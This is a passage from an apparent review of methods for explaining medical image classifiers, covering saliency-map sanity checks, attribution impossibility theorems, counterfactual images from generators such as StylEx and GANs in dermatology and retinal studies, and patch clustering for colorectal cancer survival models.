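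Abnormal new vessels are unlikely to be the main reason why the classifier recognises men, because only 100 of the 2,967 photographs showed proliferative disease, 41 of them from men and 59 from women. The classifiers may not need signs of disease at all, because the group's earlier classifier for healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.73. Delavari and colleagues point out that the new classifiers did about as well with fewer training images, which may mean that diseased eyes contain extra information about sex. But the confidence intervals, 0.67 to 0.79 for healthy eyes and 0.70 to 0.79 for the better diabetic classifier, overlap almost entirely.

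Grad-CAM may even produce part of the contrast between men's and women's heat maps. Suppose the classifier checks every macula for a single property that is more common in women, and predicts "female" when it is present and "male" when it is absent. For a "female" prediction, the map highlights the macula as evidence for that class. For a "male" prediction, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which removes anything at the macula that counts against "male", so the map marks whatever weaker evidence exists elsewhere. The maps would then differ between the sexes even though the classifier relied on the macula in every eye.

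Heat maps of misclassified eyes would help show whether the maps reflect the patient's sex or the predicted sex, since the two are always the same in correctly classified eyes. The better classifier got about 31% of the test images wrong, or nearly 140 photographs. If the maps for women misclassified as men centred on the optic disc, they would reflect the prediction and would not be evidence that the disease differs between the sexes.

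### Whether a map depends on the classifier

Before interpreting a heat map, an expert needs some assurance that it describes the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new heat maps with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be describing that learning. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can do no better than chance on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

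The researchers ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and ran the first test on a large network for everyday photographs as well. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

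After randomisation, integrated gradients no longer produced the original pattern of positive and negative credit, but the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the map still resembles the picture even when the gradients are random. An expert who saw only the map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

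Delavari and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the randomisation test, and did not report running the test themselves. The fine detail in their maps, such as the outlines of vessels, may therefore come from the photographs and not from the classifier. The broad contrast between the macula and the optic disc is more reliable because it comes from the Grad-CAM part of the calculation, which passed the test.

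*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If each picture contains one object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object, since there is nothing else to mark. When the paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, simple gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. So although guided backpropagation failed the test in 2018, that does not prove it is useless for every kind of image. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network's weights and still credit the wrong region.

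### Comparing maps with radiologists and with the classifier's behaviour

For known diseases, researchers can compare a heat map with the area that a radiologist would mark. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that they compared seven heat-map methods across several network designs. Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. The same paper describes a study in which Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs and concluded that the use of such maps in medicine needs more scrutiny.

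These comparisons matter most to a doctor who wants a map to point at the disease. They are weaker evidence about whether the map is faithful to the classifier, because a mismatch may mean that the map misrepresents the classifier or that it correctly shows the classifier using something other than the lesion. The comparison is impossible for a pattern that no specialist has described, because no one can draw the correct outline.

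Other tests compare the map with the classifier's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 everyday photographs and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the map's values was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the patches were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, but the agreement was still low.

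*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* showed a classifier only the parts of each chest X-ray that a heat map ranked highest. If a map is faithful, the classifier's score should recover when only a small part of the image is visible. The paper summarises each method by the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better. A refined version of integrated gradients scored 0.735 and the ordinary version 0.711. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly selected parts.

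This low score does not show that Grad-CAM is worse than guessing. The paper recommends caution with the measure, which disagreed with a related measure and with the researchers' view of the maps. Grad-CAM may have scored low because it reveals one compact area and leaves the classifier without context, while a random selection reveals a little of the whole chest. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues had a similar problem, since its scores depended heavily on how the researchers removed patches. An expert should therefore ask which test a map has passed, because a map can do well on one and badly on another.

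### What the impossibility results assume

Some of the problems remain whichever test is used. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, another widely used method.

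For example, two classifiers could use only the brightness of one spot, and both could give a score of 0 when the spot is black and 2 at its actual brightness. Near the actual brightness, the first classifier's score stays constant while the second's changes steeply. Completeness requires the method to give the spot a credit of 2 in both cases, so an expert cannot tell from the credit whether making the spot slightly brighter would change the score.

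Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. Someone uses the credits to decide between two descriptions of how the score behaves when a feature changes near its present value, for example "it changes" and "it does not". Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of classifier. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also scores a total of 1. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the family of possible classifiers includes models that give the same outputs near the image but different outputs further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

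The guarantee concerns the worst case among all such classifiers, so a map of one particular trained network may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks per dataset and changed individual features to see whether the output responded. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, as were simple gradients and two other methods to which the theorem does not apply. These experiments tested single pixels, ten per image, while an expert is more interested in whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but it does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values have no baseline and do not add up to the score.

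The paper's practical advice is to state a precise question, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray matters, and then query the classifier many times with altered inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different obstacle. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so no ranking of the features' importance can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete all at once. The models it analyses in detail use tabular data, not images, but parts of an image are often correlated too. This might help explain why the maps from Poplin and colleagues and those from Korot and colleagues highlighted different parts of the retina. Each set of maps could be right about its own classifier without being a complete account of how the sexes differ.

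### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A heat map is most valuable to an expert when it exposes a shortcut that no one had thought of. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts in training images to test whether maps can do this. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on an artefact only if adding the artefact to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the matching class. For the normal networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

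They then measured how closely the heat maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity. For networks that relied on the tag, simple gradients, an averaged version called SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67. An expert who looked at these maps would have a good chance of noticing the tag. But the same methods still scored 0.46 to 0.56 for normal networks that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the classifier uses the tag.

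The maps are much less helpful when the image does not contain the artefact, because there is nothing for them to mark. For X-rays without the tag, maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the same scale. The maps did differ, but an expert normally has only one classifier, with no normal one to compare it to. All the methods also performed poorly on a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

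In the dog-breed study, participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, the median with maps was still 3. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw a test of named concepts, which measures how much the classifier depends on something the user specifies.

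Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. A radiologist might also notice a strange highlight that a layperson would miss. But the participants knew what dogs look like, whereas an expert studying an unfamiliar pattern has no such knowledge to judge what is strange.

### What maps are still good for

Heat maps can nevertheless reveal gross errors quickly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on held-out images from the same search but was 82% accurate on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%.

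The map was enough in this case because anyone could see that a face is not evidence of a profession. The researchers did not need to know whether the network used the hair, the jaw or the skin, because the same remedy would work for each. A map is also enough when it marks the border of an X-ray or a printed label, as in the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on text markers. A Grad-CAM map also takes little computation, so a researcher can check thousands of images for highlights in places that should not matter.

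To use maps in this way, a researcher should include images that contain the suspected artefact and make the map for the class that the artefact might predict, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. If the map highlights the artefact, the researcher should then add it to other images or remove it and see whether the prediction changes. If the map highlights nothing suspicious, the classifier may still use a shortcut that is spread across the image, such as blur or contrast, or one that lies inside the anatomy the expert expected the map to highlight.

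Recent work has made some heat maps more faithful, but their main limitation is still that they show only locations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network that builds its decision from separate patches, so the map comes from the model itself. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, as faithful maps should, though they were testing their own method. In 2026, faithfulness still varied between models in *Attention Without Grounding* and between heat-map methods in the study by Poolpol and colleagues. Even with a more faithful map of the macula, an ophthalmologist would still have to find out which of the macula's properties the classifier uses.

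## Showing experts images altered to change the decision

A counterfactual image can show an ophthalmologist whether a classifier responds to pale skin or to eyeliner, which a heat map marking the edge of the eyelid cannot. It shows the same eye with paler skin or thicker eyeliner, together with the new score. The ophthalmologist compares the altered image with the original and describes the difference. This description is a hypothesis about the pattern that still needs testing.

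### How a program makes a counterfactual image

The program has to change the classifier's output, stay close to the original image and keep the result realistic. For an original image x, a classifier f and a target output t, it looks for the image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

D(f(x′), t) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ R(x′)

D measures how far the classifier's output is from the target, d measures how far the new image is from the original, and R measures how unrealistic the new image is. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much d and R count.

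Without the last term, an expert would often see no difference between the original and altered images. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The program can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and lower every other pixel by the same amount. The score then rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the decision, but nobody would notice a 1% change in brightness. Ilyas and colleagues used such alterations to make a network mistake one category for another.

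Most methods make the altered images realistic by training a generator, a network that produces images, against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a GAN to examine skin cancer classifiers.

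Their generator takes a photograph and one of ten target outputs, from 0.05 (almost certainly benign) to 0.95 (almost certainly malignant). Training penalises it if the discriminator can identify the new image as fake, if the skin cancer classifier's output misses the target, or if the generator cannot turn the altered image back into roughly the original. The last penalty discourages the generator from swapping one mole for an unrelated one, because it would then lose the information needed to restore the first.

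The weight given to restoring the original image affects what an expert can see. DeGrave and colleagues adapted an earlier method that used a weight of 100. They gradually lowered it to 3, judging by eye when the altered images still resembled the originals but differed perceptibly. The researchers therefore partly chose how large the visible changes were.

### StylEx and its panel

A counterfactual image often changes several things at once. A mole may become darker and pinker and lose its hair, so the expert cannot tell which change affected the classifier's decision. StylEx, a method from Google, tries to vary one property at a time. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight predictions from photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays.

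The researchers first trained a classifier and then a generator based on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose "style" coordinates control different aspects of an image. An encoder converts a real image into these coordinates so that the generator can redraw it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes two additions to the usual training. A reconstruction loss penalises the generator if the redrawn image does not resemble the original, and a classifier loss penalises it if the classifier gives the two images different probabilities. Without the classifier loss, the generator could omit a faint sign that hardly changes the image's overall appearance but affects the classifier's output.

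A program then raises and lowers one coordinate at a time by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, redraws the image and records how much the classifier's prediction changes. It ranks the coordinates by the share of images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15, and discards any that change predictions in opposite directions. Each remaining coordinate is a candidate property, which Lang and colleagues call an attribute.

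Finally, the researchers showed the altered images to a panel. It included an ophthalmologist for the eye images, a specialist chest radiologist for the X-rays, machine learning engineers and social scientists. The medical specialist described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the change might help to predict the label. These are the main attributes from the paper:

| Prediction | AUC | Changes that raised the score | Panel's view |
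|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection | Known signs |
| Smoking | 0.71 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounded |
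| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably patient selection |
| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Unexplained |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Different exposure | Probably confounded |
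| Black race, from X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unresolved |
| Black race, from X-ray | 0.96 | Lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | Probably confounded |

The known signs serve as a check on the method. Clinicians already use lens spokes to recognize a type of cataract, so a method that failed to find them would be of little use for finding anything subtler. Some of the classifiers were weak. Lang and colleagues aimed for AUCs of about 0.8 or more, to be sure there was something to explain, but those for smoking and high blood sugar reached only about 0.7.

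The eyeliner is a good example of how a panel can use an altered image. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and they found that adding eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the person was female. The panel concluded that eyeliner was probably a confounder and that developers would need to deal with it before considering the classifier for use.

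The pale ring around the cornea was harder to explain. The ring is more common in older people, who also tend to have higher blood sugar, so a thicker ring should have raised the score, but it lowered the score instead. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suspected that the older people who remained in the programme were unusually healthy. An expert who knew only the biology, and not how the programme refers patients, could easily have invented a protective effect to explain the lower score.

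The altered X-rays gave the panel a specific shortcut to investigate for race. Collarbones sit higher in an X-ray taken from the front of a patient in bed than in one taken from behind a standing patient. The panel expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but the classifier associated higher collarbones with patients who were not Black. White patients were overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this dataset, which fits that association. Lotter had found by other means that the way hospitals take X-rays influences race predictions. Neither result shows how much of the AUC of 0.96 comes from such differences.

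The more conspicuous bones may reflect bone density, since denser bones stand out more and studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel declined to call this biological, because nutrition, environment or unmeasured artefacts could also explain it. The classifiers of Banerjee and colleagues also still predicted race accurately without bone density. A counterfactual image identifies something that influences the score, but other properties may carry the same information.

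Two attributes might be discoveries. Paler eyelid margins could reflect a disease of the eyelids' oil glands that is more common in people with diabetes, although make-up and hygiene could also contribute. More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, made the classifier more likely to predict "male", the opposite of what earlier research would suggest. The panel thought that the men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents differences associated with sex as an example of a previously unknown and physiologically plausible finding. The association between visible choroidal vessels and sex will remain unexplained until someone measures the choroid in another group of people and accounts for these factors.

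A written description of an image can misstate even the direction of an effect. Lang and colleagues write in one place that the classifier rates overexposed, darker chest X-rays as more abnormal, and in another that it does so for underexposed ones. The panel's explanation, that portable machines produce more variable exposures and are used on sicker patients, would fit either version.

Lang and colleagues report that some attributes were clearly visible in the animations, but the specialists could not describe them or suggest a reason for them. StylEx also works best on standardised images, and the researchers expect it to struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, angle and lighting vary.

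We cannot tell from the study how reliable the panel's judgements are. The panel discussed each change knowing what the classifier was predicting, and a single medical specialist covered each type of image. The panel caught one artefact, the eyeliner, but the researchers did not plant any artefacts to test how many it would catch.

### What two dermatologists named

DeGrave and colleagues relied less on group discussion and more on blinded, repeated judgements. They studied five classifiers: two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition. The task was to tell melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. None of the classifiers did satisfactorily on 282 photographs that could not have been in their training data.

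The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections. One held 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken with a magnifying instrument that doctors place on the skin, and the other held 889 ordinary clinical photographs. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. If the generator slightly blurs everything it draws, the blur would show up as a difference between an altered image and the original, but not between the two altered versions.

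Two board-certified dermatologists examined 960 pairs of images, made from 192 original images for each of the five classifiers. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then recorded every difference they could see. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new terms.

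Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs of images. Darker pigment usually made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to irregular networks of pigment, the number of colours in the mole, or a bluish-white veil, all of which dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma.

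The dermatologists also named properties of the surrounding skin that are not in the usual diagnostic guidelines: brown spots, hair, the depth of skin grooves and an overall pink tint. The direction of the effect often varied between classifiers. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference and consistently went with a malignant prediction. The generator could not separate skin tone from lighting, so we cannot tell from the images whether the classifiers respond to dark skin itself, to underexposed photographs or to both. Either response could make the classifiers less reliable for patients with dark skin.

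The study used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between each dermatologist and the classifier on which of the two images looked more malignant. It did not use kappa to measure whether the two dermatologists named the same differences. The results are therefore evidence of whether classifiers and experts judge the same images to be more malignant, but much weaker evidence of whether a second expert would describe the change in the same way. Most classifiers generally agreed with the dermatologists, but ModelDerm had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. Scanoma agreed with them best on both collections, although other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts is a poor guide to which classifier is most accurate.

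DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of the named features on real photographs. They digitally shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, changing nothing else, and reran the classifiers. Pinker images made DeepDerm more likely to predict a benign mole and Scanoma more likely to predict melanoma, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

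This is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance, because the test did not involve the generator. But the test covers only one of the many properties that the dermatologists named. No reliable tool existed for adding, say, an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other properties still comes from the generated images.

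### Patterns that experts had not described

In several other fields, researchers have used altered images to describe patterns that specialists had missed or never measured. The studies differ most in how the researchers checked these descriptions.

In *Interpretable deep learning uncovers cellular properties in label-free live cell images that are predictive of highly metastatic melanoma*, Zaritsky, Jamieson and colleagues (2021) studied tumour cells from patients, some of which spread efficiently to other organs when implanted in mice and some of which did not. The difference was too subtle for an expert to identify in the microscope images. The researchers trained a network to compress each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and redraw the cell from it. They then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. When they exaggerated the numbers that mattered most to the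 classifier and redrew the cells, those that spread efficiently had more pseudopodia, the extensions that cells use to crawl, and scattered more light.

They tested this description on live cells that switched on their own between a state the classifier associated with low spread and one it associated with high spread. The visible changes in these unaltered cells supported the description. In a separate test, they used the classifier to predict how well other melanoma cell lines would spread and confirmed the predictions in mice. The mouse results support the classifier's ability to predict spread, but they don't test the description. Neither test shows that the extensions cause the cancer to spread.

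Zaritsky's group later developed DISCOVER, which Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement applied to in vitro fertilization*. It trains a generator so that each coordinate controls a different visual property that affects the classifier, then exaggerates the properties one at a time. The researchers used it on a classifier that grades the appearance of embryos in fertility treatment. They compared the properties that embryologists already knew with measurements of the embryos, and found others that nobody had explicitly measured. Because the classifier grades appearance, the new properties help explain what makes an embryo look good, but not necessarily what makes a pregnancy more likely.

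At a synapse, one nerve cell releases a chemical transmitter that acts on another. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which of six transmitters a fly synapse releases from images of the synapse. The network was right for 87% of individual synapses, although specialists had no general way to identify the transmitter from these images.

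To find out what the classifier used, the researchers generated a version of a synapse that it assigned to a different transmitter. They then copied changed regions back into the original image and looked for a small set that was enough to change its decision. This removed the generator's other changes, which the decision did not depend on. The procedure tests whether the classifier uses the changed region, and a person then has to describe the difference. Eckstein and colleagues reported subtle but significant differences in fine structure between the transmitter types. The labels came from separate experiments on the nerve cells, so these differences concern biology and not merely how specialists had graded the images.

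The study that most carefully separates naming a pattern from testing it is an economics paper, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They trained a model to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would order jail before trial, then used a GAN to produce pairs of faces that differed in predicted risk of detention. Lay people guessed which face had the higher risk, learned whether they were right, and described what they thought the difference was. Many mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

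Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming. The ratings predicted both the model's output and the judges' decisions. Well-groomed defendants were less likely to go to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan next produced pairs of faces that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and people who viewed them named a second feature, how heavy or full the face looked. Defendants with fuller faces were more likely to be released. Neither demographic characteristics such as race nor facial traits from earlier psychology research explained these findings.

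A radiology group could follow the same design. One group of specialists would name the change in altered images, and another would score the named property in real images without knowing the diagnosis or the classifier's output. If the scores did not predict the label, the name would be wrong or incomplete, however convincing the altered images looked. The mug-shot study did not need experts to produce the names, perhaps because everyone has a lifetime of practice describing faces, whereas few people have words for the texture of a choroid.

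### Whether the change comes from the generator

The main objection to altered images is that a second network, the generator, produces them. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that this amounts to explaining one black box with another. A change in the image may reflect the classifier's decision rule, the kinds of image the generator has learned to draw, or an accident of the generator's training, and the expert cannot easily tell which.

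A generator can add something that the classifier does not use. DeGrave and colleagues found that this could happen in the earlier method they adapted, because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same output from the classifier. If photographs with high melanoma scores often included a ruler, for example, training would reward the generator for drawing a ruler in its "malignant" images even if the classifier did not use rulers. The researchers removed this incentive by having the discriminator compare generated images with real images of every kind.

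A generator can also leave out something that the classifier uses. The earlier design lost fine details such as hair. DeGrave and colleagues replaced it with one that preserved them, and hair turned out to influence some of the classifiers. The dermatologists might never have mentioned hair if they had seen images from the earlier design.

An invisible change is hardest to detect when a visible one accompanies it. A generated mole might look darker and also contain a faint texture that alone changes the classifier's decision. The dermatologist would name the darkness. Comparing a benign version with a malignant one does not help, because the texture could differ between them too. Retraining the generator from scratch is not enough either. DeGrave and colleagues did this and found that the new generators changed the same attributes, but generators with the same design and training data may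 also make the same invisible changes. The colour-shift test is more convincing because it changes the named property in real images without using the generator.

Dermatologists can also record only what they notice. In his thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) discusses the possibility of "AI-specific" attributes that people have difficulty recognising, with the prediction of sex from the retina as a possible example. People might be able to learn such attributes, in which case an altered image can help by exaggerating the change. But the attributes might instead be as imperceptible as the slight alterations that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which would leave the expert with nothing to describe.

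Kelly and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a generator's own tendencies can shape the altered images. They compared several methods on brain scans and skin photographs, including a GAN designed for medical images. The GAN changed the classifier's decision for most brain scans, but its altered images resembled one another much more than the original scans did. It seems to have learned one narrow transformation and applied it to every scan. An expert might have mistaken that transformation for the features the classifier associates with a tumour.

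This result may not apply to other generators. The scans came from only 110 patients, the skin collection contained 1,250 images, and the researchers trained the GAN with its default settings. Lang and colleagues trained their generators on far larger collections, with a loss that tied each redrawn image to its original.

### Methods that work from the classifier

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines parts of real images instead of using generated ones. It lets a user replace part of a heart scan, such as the muscle of the left ventricle, with the same part from another patient's scan and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Two medical experts found this useful for checking a classifier against what they knew about the heart, but doubted that the combined hearts were always clinically plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on each other. The user can swap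 only parts that a program has already learned to outline, so the method is better suited to testing a suspected pattern than to finding a new one.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the classifier's own embedding. In most networks, the final layer separates two classes with a flat boundary, which their method, Mirror-CFE, treats as a mirror. Let z be the embedding of the original image, w the difference between the final layer's weights for the new class and the old one, and b the corresponding difference between its constants. The method moves along the line

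z(k) = z − 2k [(w·z + b) / ‖w‖²] w

where k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the embedding lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it has reached its mirror image, where the classifier's preference between the two classes is reversed.

For example, an embedding z = (−1, −3), with w = (3, 4) and b = 0, has a score w·z + b of −15, so the classifier favours the old class. At k = 0.5 the embedding is (0.8, −0.6) and the score is 0. At k = 1 it is (2.6, 1.8) and the score is 15. This path is the shortest route across the boundary, and it depends entirely on the classifier.

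An expert cannot look at an embedding, so the method has to turn it back into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator against a discriminator, much as earlier methods do. They keep the classifier unchanged and train the generator to produce images that the classifier gives the intended embedding and probabilities. This ties the generator more closely to the classifier than training it separately would. But many different pictures can produce the same embedding, and the generator still determines which of them the expert sees.

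In the published examples, the handwritten digits show small, sensible edits just after the decision changes. In the blood cell example and two of the three clothing examples, however, Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first altered image as adversarial, meaning that the classifier changes its answer without a meaningful visible change. The images become easier to interpret as k approaches 1.

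Chowdhury and colleagues also blurred the altered images, because blurring should destroy a faint, noise-like alteration. The classifier still assigned 99% of these first images to the new class, for digits, clothing and blood cells alike. But the examples they call adversarial came from the same sets, possibly because some changes, such as a slight shift in brightness over a large area, are hard to see and still survive blurring. The blur test therefore cannot guarantee that an expert will see what changed the decision. No experts took part in the study, which also used celebrities' faces.

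Kelly and colleagues do not use a generator. Their method starts with an image that the classifier has labelled healthy and finds the most similar image labelled diseased. A program has already identified which pixels in the diseased image are enough to produce the diagnosis when all the others are covered. The method collects the brightness and colour values of those pixels. It then chooses a small patch of the healthy image and shifts the values of each pixel in the patch step by step towards the nearest of the collected values. If the decision does not change, it tries a larger patch.

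The procedure gives the same result every time, and a clinician can choose where to put the patch. The best version changed the decision for 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping the images fairly similar to the originals. It changed the decision for 67% of 277 skin photographs, with a looser limit on how similar the images had to stay. The GAN and a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, changed the decision for more of the skin photographs when the researchers allowed larger changes, but they often replaced much of the original picture.

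This answers the narrow form of the objection, since no second network draws the image. But the result still depends on the collection of diseased images, the measure of similarity, the shape of the patch and the value that the program uses to cover pixels. That value can matter a great deal, as it did in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues.

The method also transfers pixel values without the shape and texture of the diseased area, because the program removes duplicate values and sorts the rest by size. If a classifier responds to brightness, as it might for a tumour on a brain scan, the altered patch could show this clearly. But if it responds to a pigment network, the patch may change the decision without containing one, and a dermatologist would see only a discoloured area.

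Kelly and colleagues choose not to make their altered images realistic. They argue that an audit should expose a classifier that changes its diagnosis in response to a small change that no disease could produce, and an unrealistic patch is informative for that purpose. Such a patch is much less useful to an expert who wants to learn about the disease. The classifier may also respond differently to images that don't resemble any real patient's than to real ones.

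Realistic images carry the opposite risk, because an expert may accept them too easily. Researchers who study teaching have begun to test whether doctors can tell altered chest X-rays from real ones, as in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*. Kelly and colleagues have not yet found out whether clinicians can use their patches, and no one has shown the same specialists both kinds of image to see which helps them name the pattern correctly.

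## Finding candidate features by grouping image parts

An expert can also look for patterns in real images rather than in images altered by a generator. A program cuts the images into small patches, groups patches that look alike, and finds the groups associated with high classifier scores. The expert then looks at examples from one group and describes what they have in common. The description still needs testing, but it refers to something in the original images.

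### Clusters of colorectal cancer tissue

The colon cancer feature that pathologists learned to score came from this method. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model on microscope slides to estimate a patient's risk of dying of colorectal cancer. They developed it on 3,652 cases of stage II or III disease from the Medical University of Graz. Nobody marked features on the slides that might predict survival, so the model had only the slides, how long each patient was followed and whether the patient died of the cancer.

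A first network finds the tumour and its immediate surroundings. A second network turns each patch of this area, about half a millimetre wide, into an embedding. It averages the embeddings of all the patches in a case and computes a single risk score f from the average. Training looks for weights that make this fraction large for each patient i who died of the cancer:

exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The sum runs over every patient still under observation when patient i died, including patient i. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the patient with the score of 1 dies, the fraction is 0.58. If one of the others dies, it is 0.21, and training adjusts the weights to raise that patient's score relative to the rest.

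The model separated patients who died of the cancer within five years from those who did not with an AUC of 0.698 on 1,239 held-out cases from the same period and 0.686 on 738 more recent cases. These AUCs are modest, but combining the model with nine standard clinical features, such as the patient's age and the depth of the tumour, raised the AUC over the clinical features alone by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second.

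Wulczyn and colleagues then tried to find out what the scores reflected. They used linear regression to predict each case's score s from the clinical features and measured how well the predictions ŝ fitted:

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average score. An R² of 1 means that the features predict every score exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. (The published figures include a correction for the number of features.) The clinical features had an R² of 0.18 in both groups, so they explained only 18% of the variance in the scores. Most of what the model was measuring was not in the pathology report.

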